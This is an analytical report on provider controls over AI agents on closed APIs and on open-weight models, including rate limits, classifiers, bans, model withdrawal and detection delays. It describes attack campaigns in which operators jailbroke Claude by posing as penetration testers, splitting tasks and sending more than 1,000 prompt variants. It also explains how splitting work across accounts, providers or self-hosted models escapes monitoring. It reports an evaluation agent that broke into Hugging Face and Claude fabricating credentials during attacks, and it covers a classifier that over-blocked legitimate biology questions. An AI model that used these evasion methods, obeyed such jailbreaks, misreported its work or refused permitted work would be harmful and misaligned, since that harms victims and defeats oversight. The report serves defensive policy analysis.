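# Stopping a harmful AI agent: provider controls on closed APIs and the irrevocability of open weights

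## How an AI agent runs, and who is able to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a web browser, a command line or other software. Agents send messages, write and run programs, and make phone calls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them partly by how little human oversight they work under. An agent can do harm whether or not its owner intends it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that swamps another company's servers and a romance-scam agent that its owner set up to keep conversations going with hundreds of victims. Who can stop a harmful agent, and how thoroughly, depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

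A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control every interaction you have with the helper while others let you take the helper home.

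Software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to one on someone else's computers. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests, whether or not it also developed the model. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the sender's account, and the provider can revoke a key or a whole account. Chocron and colleagues call API access the default way to deploy a capable agent, because the operator gets the strongest models immediately and avoids the cost and labour of running one.

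### One step of an agent

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds the model its context, carries out its tool calls and starts the next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, whose harness runs on the user's own machine.

Suppose the user asks the agent to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the API, where the provider's server breaks the text into tokens (numbered fragments of text), runs the model on them and sends back the output.

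That output can be a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its settings. In this case the model returns a call to the command line with an instruction to print the README. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet. The harness reads the call, runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the provider. The model produces its next output from that prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

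Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the arrangement between a provider and its customer as "one request, one model turn", after which the customer's application decides what to do. During six hours of work, an agent's harness must therefore send the provider a new request for every step, and the provider can refuse any of them.

### What a refusal stops

When a provider refuses the next request, the harness gets an error instead of a tool call, and the agent has no next action. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists among the benefits of remote APIs that a provider can identify users, limit their request rate and block them at any time.

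The refusal does not undo steps the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. A program it started on a server keeps running, because an ordinary program needs nothing further from the model. Programs that themselves call a model are an exception. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes malware that contains API keys and has a commercial model generate part of its logic while it runs. Once the provider revokes the keys, the malware can no longer generate that logic.

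A break-in from July 2026 shows what damage can remain after an agent is stopped. An autonomous agent system got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then had to close the security hole, remove the intruder's footholds, rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, from an evaluation. OpenAI could have refused every further request as soon as it noticed, but Hugging Face would still have had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

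Hugging Face could not have asked for such a refusal at the time, because it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether a provider was involved. Chocron and colleagues describe this as a gap in what each side can observe. The provider can see the requests and the account that sent them, but not the agent's tools or the machine they run on. It learns what a command did only from what the harness sends back, which the operator may have reworded. The victim can see the damage but not which account the provider would need to refuse. In the Hugging Face case, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

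Some providers now run more of the agent than just the model. With Managed Agents, a service for business customers, Anthropic also runs the harness and, by default, the sandbox, a walled-off environment where the agent's code runs. A provider that runs both should be able to shut down programs as well as refuse requests, at least when the programs are inside the sandbox. If customers keep the sandbox on their own infrastructure, the tools are again out of the provider's reach.

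Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its harness the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". Anthropic's engineers separated the two so that either could fail without taking the other down. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log of past events and resumes from the last one. They did this for reliability, but it also means that an agent isn't tied to one place. Anyone who has the log and access to a model can restart it.

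With Codex, the user holds most of that log, because Codex sends the full history with each request instead of relying on the server to store it. A user whom OpenAI cuts off could in principle give the log to a different model. That model couldn't use the earlier reasoning or the condensed memory that replaces an overlong history, because both are encrypted and Bolin says OpenAI's server decrypts them. But the commands, their results, and the files the agent has written are in plain text. This is speculative, but switching models would probably lose some time and not much else.

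### From internal use to public weights

Between a model that never leaves its developer and one that anybody can download there are several intermediate forms of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up the best-known early scale from systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. It has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
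- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI put out in four sizes over nine months in 2019;
- hosted access through a website or an app;
- access through an API or a cloud service;
- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with the training data and code as well.

The developer can also gate any level between the two ends by choosing who gets access. Gating works tolerably for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw access later. Solaiman considered it unreliable for downloads because a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their login or pass the weights on. Staged release has a similar weakness. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

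Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a scale with seven levels. It sensibly drops staged release, which concerns when people get access rather than what they get. It splits API access into two levels because some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). The examples run from Google's Flamingo (fully closed) through Midjourney v7 (hosted), Claude 4 (API) and GPT-5 (API with fine-tuning) to Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download. The top two levels are models with published data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. People usually call the first four levels "closed".

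For stopping an agent, by far the most important line on this scale is the one that Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws where the weights become public. Before that point, a developer can update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The developer can do none of this to copies downloaded after release, and it cannot recall them. Whether the training data is released too matters to researchers, but an agent runs just as well without it.

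### Four arrangements

An open-weight model may be running in several places at once, so its release level does not determine who can stop a particular agent. The developer and any hosting company that has downloaded the weights may sell access to the model, and users may run it themselves, which is called self-hosting. Solaiman and colleagues use that term whether the user owns the machine or rents it from a cloud company.

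| Arrangement | Who sees the requests | Who can refuse them | Where else the user can get the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's API | The developer | The developer | Only from a company that the developer supplies, if there is one |
| Open-weight model on its developer's API | The developer | The developer | Any other host, or the user's own or rented hardware |
| The same open-weight model at another hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company | Any other host, the developer's API, or the user's own or rented hardware |
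| The same open-weight model, self-hosted | The user | The user | The user already has a copy |

An agent running on Anthropic's or DeepSeek's API stops when the company refuses to serve it. After a ban, the user of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's can continue with the same model elsewhere, but the user of a closed model such as Anthropic's has to get back in through another account or switch to a different model.

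When a separate company hosts a model, the model's developer no longer controls who can use it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* uses that model to show customers how to send requests to outside hosts. Each request needs a Hugging Face access token, so a company other than OpenAI can still close the account behind it. The requests may pass through two companies, because Hugging Face forwards them to the host. Hugging Face states on its *Security & Compliance* page that it does not store the requests' contents, and it refers customers to each host's own data policy. How closely anyone monitors such an agent therefore depends on the host.

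Closed models can also run on other companies' computers. Amazon runs models from several developers on its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Data protection* states that these developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to what customers send and receive. AWS's *Data retention* describes an exception for certain models, which customers can use only with a setting that allows Amazon to keep usage data and share it with the developer. A closed model therefore always has some provider that can refuse a request, though the company reading the request may not be the one that trained the model.

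When a user self-hosts a model, there is no model provider to stop the agent. A cloud company that rents out the hardware can switch the machines off, but it doesn't handle the agent's individual requests, so it has no opportunity to refuse one. Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted agents from their tracing scheme because it works by searching a provider's logs, and here there are none. They do include agents that use open-weight models at commercial hosts. An agent on an open-weight model is therefore out of a provider's reach only while its user makes the effort to self-host.

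Running a model without a provider does take money and work. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), a paper on running programming agents inside virtual machines, notes that a hosted model sends the user's prompts and context to the provider, while a local one leaves the user to handle the computing and maintenance, possibly on hardware too limited for a good model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the graphics processors for DeepSeek v3, then among the strongest open-weight models, would cost at least $256,000, with servers on top. Much smaller models ran on a personal computer. An organisation with steady use can save money by hosting its own model. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on frontier models for organisations that want control over their own AI, reports that self-hosting the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost 19.7% less than buying it from outside hosts. For a well-funded operator,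 then, doing without a provider may cost little extra or even save money.

Switching an agent from a provider's model to one on the user's own machine takes little work on the agent itself. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) lists three addresses to which the same harness can send its requests. Two belong to OpenAI, one for ChatGPT logins and one for API keys. The third is on the user's own machine, and a single option selects it without changing the tools, the files or the loop. How much more damage could an agent with a browser, a command line and ample money do if it ran on a copy of a model that its user holds, rather than on a model whose provider can refuse the next request?

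## The controls a provider holds over an agent on its API

A provider can refuse an agent's next request, send back weaker answers, slow the requests down, ask who is behind them, or withdraw the model from every customer at once. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the early case for keeping such options open. The paper argues that instead of handing over an AI system, a developer should let people use it through an interface that restricts what they can do and keeps them from modifying or copying the system. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer that hosts its own model can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

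In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an incident plan for models that prove dangerous after release. They sorted a developer's responses into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. They advised developers to agree these measures with customers in advance. They expected developers to hesitate over a full shutdown because it reduces revenue, harms their reputation, and breaks the products that customers have built on the model. The milder responses are valuable largely because a company might be more willing to use them.

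Providers now have most of these controls in some form.

| Control | Function | How soon it acts | What the provider must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and spending limits | Slowing | At all times | Nothing about the use |
| Classifiers on requests and replies | Preventing and detecting | Before the reply goes out | What harmful requests look like |
| Review of logs | Detecting | After the requests | Which activity deserves a closer look |
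| Reports to targets and authorities | Warning victims | After an investigation | Whom the agent is targeting |
| Revoking a key | Interrupting | At about the next request | That the use is harmful, and which key it runs on |
| Banning an account or organisation | Interrupting | At about the next request | That the use is harmful, and who is responsible |
| Identity checks and regional limits | Identifying the user and preventing | Before access | The user's papers or location |
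| Changing the model or its safeguards | Preventing | Days to weeks | A specific weakness |
| Withdrawing the model | Interrupting everyone | Hours | That the model as a whole is too risky to serve |

### Rate and spending limits

A limit on requests restricts how fast an agent can act, even if nobody has noticed the agent. Anthropic caps each customer organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute. An agent makes one request per step, so the agents on a single account could take up to 240,000 steps an hour.

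An agent doing real work would reach the token limits before the request limit. The same tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute, or only 100 per request at the maximum request rate. Suppose each step produces 500 output tokens and adds 2,000 tokens of new input, such as the contents of a file. The output limit then allows 800 steps a minute, or 48,000 an hour. The input limit of 2 million tokens a minute would allow slightly more, because Anthropic doesn't count prompt text cached from earlier steps.

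One agent can't come near this rate because it has to wait for each reply and each command. At an assumed ten seconds a step, it takes 360 steps an hour, so the account could run about 130 agents in parallel. The rate limit therefore doesn't slow a single harmful agent, but it does limit how many the account can run at once.

Spending limits take effect sooner. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a step of this size with another 50,000 tokens of cached history costs about three cents. The lowest standard tier has a monthly cap of $500, enough for roughly 16,700 steps. The swarm would reach that cap in 21 minutes and the lone agent in about 46 hours. Requests then fail until the first of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The highest standard tier has a cap of $200,000, enough for nearly 28 hours at that tier's full speed of 240,000 such steps an hour. Customers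 with negotiated terms have no monthly cap.

Anthropic may start new organisations below these limits and raises their limits automatically as they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Creating more API keys doesn't help a user get around the limits, because they apply to the whole organisation. But the limits work without any knowledge of what an agent is doing, so they can't distinguish an intruder from a busy software company. Setting them low enough to hinder one harmful agent would also hinder nearly all of a provider's customers.

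### Classifiers on requests and replies

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads a conversation as it happens and blocks harmful requests or replies. Checking everything with a large classifier takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

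Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, offered to vetted partners, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build the biology classifier by writing rules that separate permitted from restricted content, producing training data from those rules, and training the classifier on the data. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. An agent therefore still gets an answer and keeps running, with a weaker model for that step. The provider doesn't have to know who the user is, and the account stays open.

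A classifier can block legitimate requests as well as miss dangerous ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it preferred frustrating legitimate users to missing a dangerous request. Two months later it retrained the classifier, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to the weaker model. Most of the requests diverted before the retraining were therefore acceptable by Anthropic's later standard.

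Users can also get past a classifier with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that evades a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when Anthropic wrote this, three weeks after the launch, but the company thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

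Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. At 800 requests a minute, this takes less than a minute. A classifier that judges each attempt separately can't detect the pattern, so someone has to store the attempts and compare them.

### Logs, investigators and warnings

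OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts, responses and its classifiers' outputs. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for the Fable and Mythos models and, according to its *API and data retention*, may keep material from a flagged session for up to two years.

Anthropic logs conversations from these models, but staff can open them only through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged something. A small group of approved reviewers reads them, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. An investigation of a harmful agent will therefore usually start from an automatic flag. If the agent has been running for three months, the investigator gets the last 30 days of its requests plus whatever the system flagged earlier.

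Investigators can learn much more about misuse than a classifier's output shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude and names the kinds of organisation it targeted. The company's threat team identified more than 20 separate targets from the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. A provider with such a list can warn the targets, or ask the authorities to, so that a victim in Hugging Face's position doesn't have to find the provider first.

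A warned victim can also change stolen passwords, which would otherwise still work after the provider had cut off the agent. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so the company decides when to share it.

### Revoking keys and banning accounts

Revoking a key should take effect at about the next request, and it leaves the rest of the account working. This suits a case where a thief has stolen an honest customer's key, although any of the customer's own software that uses the key will also fail. If the customer is the culprit, the provider has to close the account or the whole organisation, because the customer could otherwise create a new key.

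Detecting misuse takes longer than revoking access. In one case from Anthropic's report, criminals used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. Revoking the key at any point in those weeks would presumably have cut off their access.

A harmful agent keeps running until the provider detects the harmful use and then acts, so the number of steps it takes before a ban is its rate multiplied by the sum of those two delays. At 360 steps an hour, an agent that went undetected for three weeks would take about 181,000 steps. If the provider then needed another hour to revoke the key, the agent would take only 360 more. Faster revocation therefore prevents few steps unless detection is already fast.

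Those 181,000 steps would cost about $5,400 at the price worked out above. A $500 cap on a new account would have stopped the agent after two days, even if nobody had noticed it. If the agent used a key stolen from a large company, the company's higher limits would apply and the bill might not stand out. Spending limits therefore protect best against agents on small and new accounts.

### Identity checks and regional limits

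Providers ban accounts, and identity checks are supposed to tie each account to a person. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a physical government-issued ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Businesses may have to supply their legal name, registered address, tax or registration number and intended use, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

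These checks control access to particular products, features and models. A customer who fails can keep their existing access, and one who never verifies can still run an agent on anything OpenAI offers without verification. OpenAI also learns little about a customer's intent from a passed check. Verification does make a later ban harder to evade, because the banned person can't verify again with the same passport.

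A provider that doesn't know who its users are may be unable to cut off some of them without cutting off everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regional block would not have been enough, because it filters users by location and the order concerned nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

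### Changing the model or withdrawing it

The June suspension indicates how fast a provider can withdraw a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. IsDown, a site that collects service notices, lists the suspension notice at 12:50 am in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). If that time is in UTC, as seems likely, the notice came about three and a half hours after the order.

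Withdrawing access from customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud took a further step. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. When a cloud company serves a model, the developer depends on that company to withdraw it.

Withdrawing a model stops every agent running on it, including those nobody has detected, but nearly all of those agents are harmless. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a harmful agent could continue on Opus 4.8. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a narrow jailbreak. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if governments applied that standard throughout the industry. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected developers to avoid a full shutdown. Anthropic's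 response fits that expectation, because it carried one out within hours but only when the government required it.

A provider that has the choice will usually change its safeguards instead. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming, and it restored Fable 5 on July 1. Such a change applies to all accounts at once, including those whose requests the provider doesn't store. However, the provider must already know about the weakness, and the people who exploited it keep their accounts.

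A developer can also go back to an older version of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which it can do only after the jailbreak has been detected.

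### What a provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards prompts and replies after answering. Classifiers still scan each request, and Anthropic may keep what they flag, but the provider can no longer compare unflagged requests with one another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

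OpenAI reserves the right to end the arrangement for a particular customer and model when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an honest company with one bad employee but would alert a customer who was the suspect.

Anthropic at first required everyone who wanted its strongest models to accept data retention, and AWS offers some models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only with data sharing. Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the same problem with Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without showing their contents to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system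 that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage.

The two designs differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue itself. These alerts work well against a thief using the customer's key, and they may reach the customer sooner than a provider's investigator would. They are of little use if the customer is behind the agent or nobody reads the queue.

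Until its system is ready, Anthropic gives eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the strongest publicly available Claude models. For these customers, the models run without the comparison across requests that Anthropic introduced for these models. Large, regulated companies are unlikely attackers, but their keys are valuable to steal, and Anthropic says that misuse of stolen company credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

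Cloud platforms further divide the records of an agent's activity. Even for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where 30-day retention applies on every platform, Anthropic states that data retained on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in the cloud company's environment. If an operator splits its activity between an Anthropic account and an Amazon account, each company's environment could hold only part of the pattern.

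Even with full logs, a provider can't always tell what an agent is for, because a harmful project can consist of steps that programmers and office workers request every day, none objectionable on its own. Agents are in one respect easier to judge than chat users, because a harness such as Codex sends the whole history with each request, so a classifier can assess the latest step in light of the earlier ones. The operator can prevent this by splitting the work across separate sessions or accounts. Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's longer retention are attempts to link the divided work. Neither would help much if the operator used several competing providers, since no single company's logs would contain the whole task.

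## How long harmful agents run before they are cut off

Time to detection is the time from when harmful use starts to when the provider recognises it. The provider then has to identify the accounts and victims involved, ban the accounts and warn the victims. These steps can overlap, since an investigator who is sure of one account can ban it while looking for the others. Providers publish more about these later steps than about time to detection. They know when they noticed the harmful use, but if their logs go back only 30 days, they may be unable to tell when it began.

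How much a delay matters depends on how fast the agent does harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike studied four campaigns run by AI agents in 2026 and found that such agents often reach their goal within an hour. A provider that takes a day to notice an agent this fast will not save the first victim, but it can still save the organisations the agent would have attacked later. Slow detection is therefore useful mainly against operators with many targets.

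Some campaigns leave more time to cut off the agent because it is idle for long periods. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. After the attackers installed their agent's software in a victim's network, the agent completed its first tasks in two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. Stealing passwords and a database a few days later took less than an hour. That was about six hours of work over three to four days, and an alarm on the second day could have prevented most of the theft. But there may have been no model provider to raise it, because the model ran on the attackers' own server.

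### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

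Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human work took five to twenty minutes. Anthropic inferred the overall share from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. It cannot see what the operators did without Claude, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

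The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group was making several requests a second. An operator working more slowly might have stayed hidden for longer, but would have got less done each day.

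Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report gives no start date, so the time to detection is unknown. Claude continued some of the work across sessions spanning several days, but part of that period may have come after Anthropic noticed.

The investigation then took ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Accounts identified on the first day would have lost access almost at once, but the last to be identified could have kept working for up to ten days after Anthropic knew about the campaign. To cut off a group that spreads its work over several accounts, the provider has to find all of them.

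The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but not its access to networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed some of that access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the bans did.

Claude's errors also hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The group broke into only a handful of its 30 targets, and since further attempts might have failed anyway, it is hard to say how many break-ins the bans prevented.

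Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and starting work on systems to detect autonomous attacks early. The two large espionage cases in its September 2026 report do not show whether this shortened the time to detection, because Anthropic gives neither a start date nor the clue that led to the group.

### Two espionage groups in the September 2026 report

Anthropic reconstructed a list of more than 20 targets from the plans and operations of GTG-20006, a Russian group. The targets were mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group.

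This group had more success than GTG-1002. It took mail from at least eight organisations, exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Anthropic describes a person making each targeting decision while Claude ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs, such as copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. Anthropic does not estimate Claude's share of the work as a percentage.

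The group's agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware if they did. Cutting the group off from Claude leaves the installed malware in place but removes the agents that kept it hidden, so security products should have a better chance of finding it. This benefit lasts until the group moves this work to another model.

GTG-10007 consisted of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university there. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and got into a retailer's production systems.

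Much of GTG-10007's work continued while its operators were away. Thirteen agents collected public documents on a schedule, and others searched security products for unreported flaws. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month, so the operation probably ran for at least that long.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity. But if a provider bans such a group after a month, it prevents only later discoveries. The group keeps any flaws its agents had already found, and can exploit each one without Claude until the manufacturer learns of it and customers install a fix.

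Late detection matters much less when the harm builds up slowly. One influence operation in the same report used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites, which a French advertising agency ran for paying clients. The operation had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages by the time Anthropic removed the account. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted hardly any real readers. Anthropic notes that it can see such operations while people are still building them, before social media companies see any of the content.

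That advantage disappears if the operator already has an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare propaganda that a local radio station broadcast every day. Anthropic found this operation only after a tip from outside investigators.

### Campaigns that outsiders found

Outside companies have discovered several campaigns that ran on commercial models. In October 2026, CrowdStrike published its report on the four agent-run campaigns, which it had observed between May and August. It could study them closely because the attackers had left their software in publicly accessible online folders. All four campaigns used Claude and got past its safeguards. The table is based on a summary of CrowdStrike's findings in kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, except for the second operator's number of targets, which comes from Mynavi News.

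| Operator | Targets | Known successes | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Spanish and English speaker | At least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina | Login details, and medical records from at least one victim | One agent chose the next step from a prepared plan and another carried it out |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | More than 20, including government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States | Government bodies in two countries | Worked almost alone in one system and divided tasks among specialised agents in another |
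| An Indonesian with limited technical training | Indonesian government bodies and private organisations | Several government domains and some companies | Followed more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions, with occasional pushes from the operator |
| A Russian-speaking group | Software and data-centre companies in Russia, Kyrgyzstan and the United States, among others | Client data from a US software supplier, and one government domain | Ran a seven-stage workflow from a single command and chose many of the methods itself |

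Mynavi News's summary says the first operator broke into at least 15 Argentine organisations, whereas kv.by's summary describes these as targets and reports that medical records were stolen from at least one. The lower figure is safer to use.

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the four operators had sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones. The two with simple harnesses still broke into many organisations. Operators needed little skill to run a campaign, but their inexperience may also have made the campaign easier to find, since an experienced operator is less likely to leave an attack server open to the public.

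CrowdStrike's discovery means that all four operators had time to do damage before any ban. That may not have taken long, since agents often reach their goal within an hour. The discovery does not prove that Anthropic had missed these operators, because Anthropic could have banned some of them earlier without publishing anything.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, revealed a much larger theft, in which hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including 195 million identities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026), Claude refused at first, and the hackers sent more than 1,000 prompts to get past its safeguards. A provider that compares stored requests should be able to see such repeated attempts. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Gambit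 did.

The hackers also used ChatGPT when they ran into problems with Claude. OpenAI said its models had refused the attempts it identified. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts. By then the hackers had the data, so the bans could protect only people whose records they had not yet taken.

CrowdStrike also found a campaign in October 2026 by Vapor Panda, an espionage group with links to China. The campaign ran mostly on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and partly on a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The agents worked on their own except at decision points, where a person stepped in. Help Net Security reports that the group began using its agent system on October 17 and attacked more than 200 organisations over the next 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed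 that the group breached nine of them.

Each day of delay exposed about 18 more targets to attack, though fewer than 5% of the targets are known to have been breached. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic took about 11 days to investigate it. A provider working at that pace would have had to notice Vapor Panda on the first day to finish investigating within the group's 11 days, although it could have banned individual accounts sooner. It is uncertain whether any provider could have stopped the group, because it could have been using DeepSeek's own API, another host or its own hardware.

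### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Published cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse, and Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had identified the accounts. They are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned in that year, chosen because it knew enough about their activity to classify it.

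The team summarized each account's activity, picked out the methods and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 recorded actions, about 17 per account. Each action is a technique that appears in an account's summary, not a single agent step. At ten seconds per step, one agent could take 13,873 steps in about 39 hours.

Most of the accounts (69%) were preparing attacks by using Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. A provider has much longer to detect an account during preparation than during a break-in, which takes a few hours, and may be able to ban it before there is a victim.

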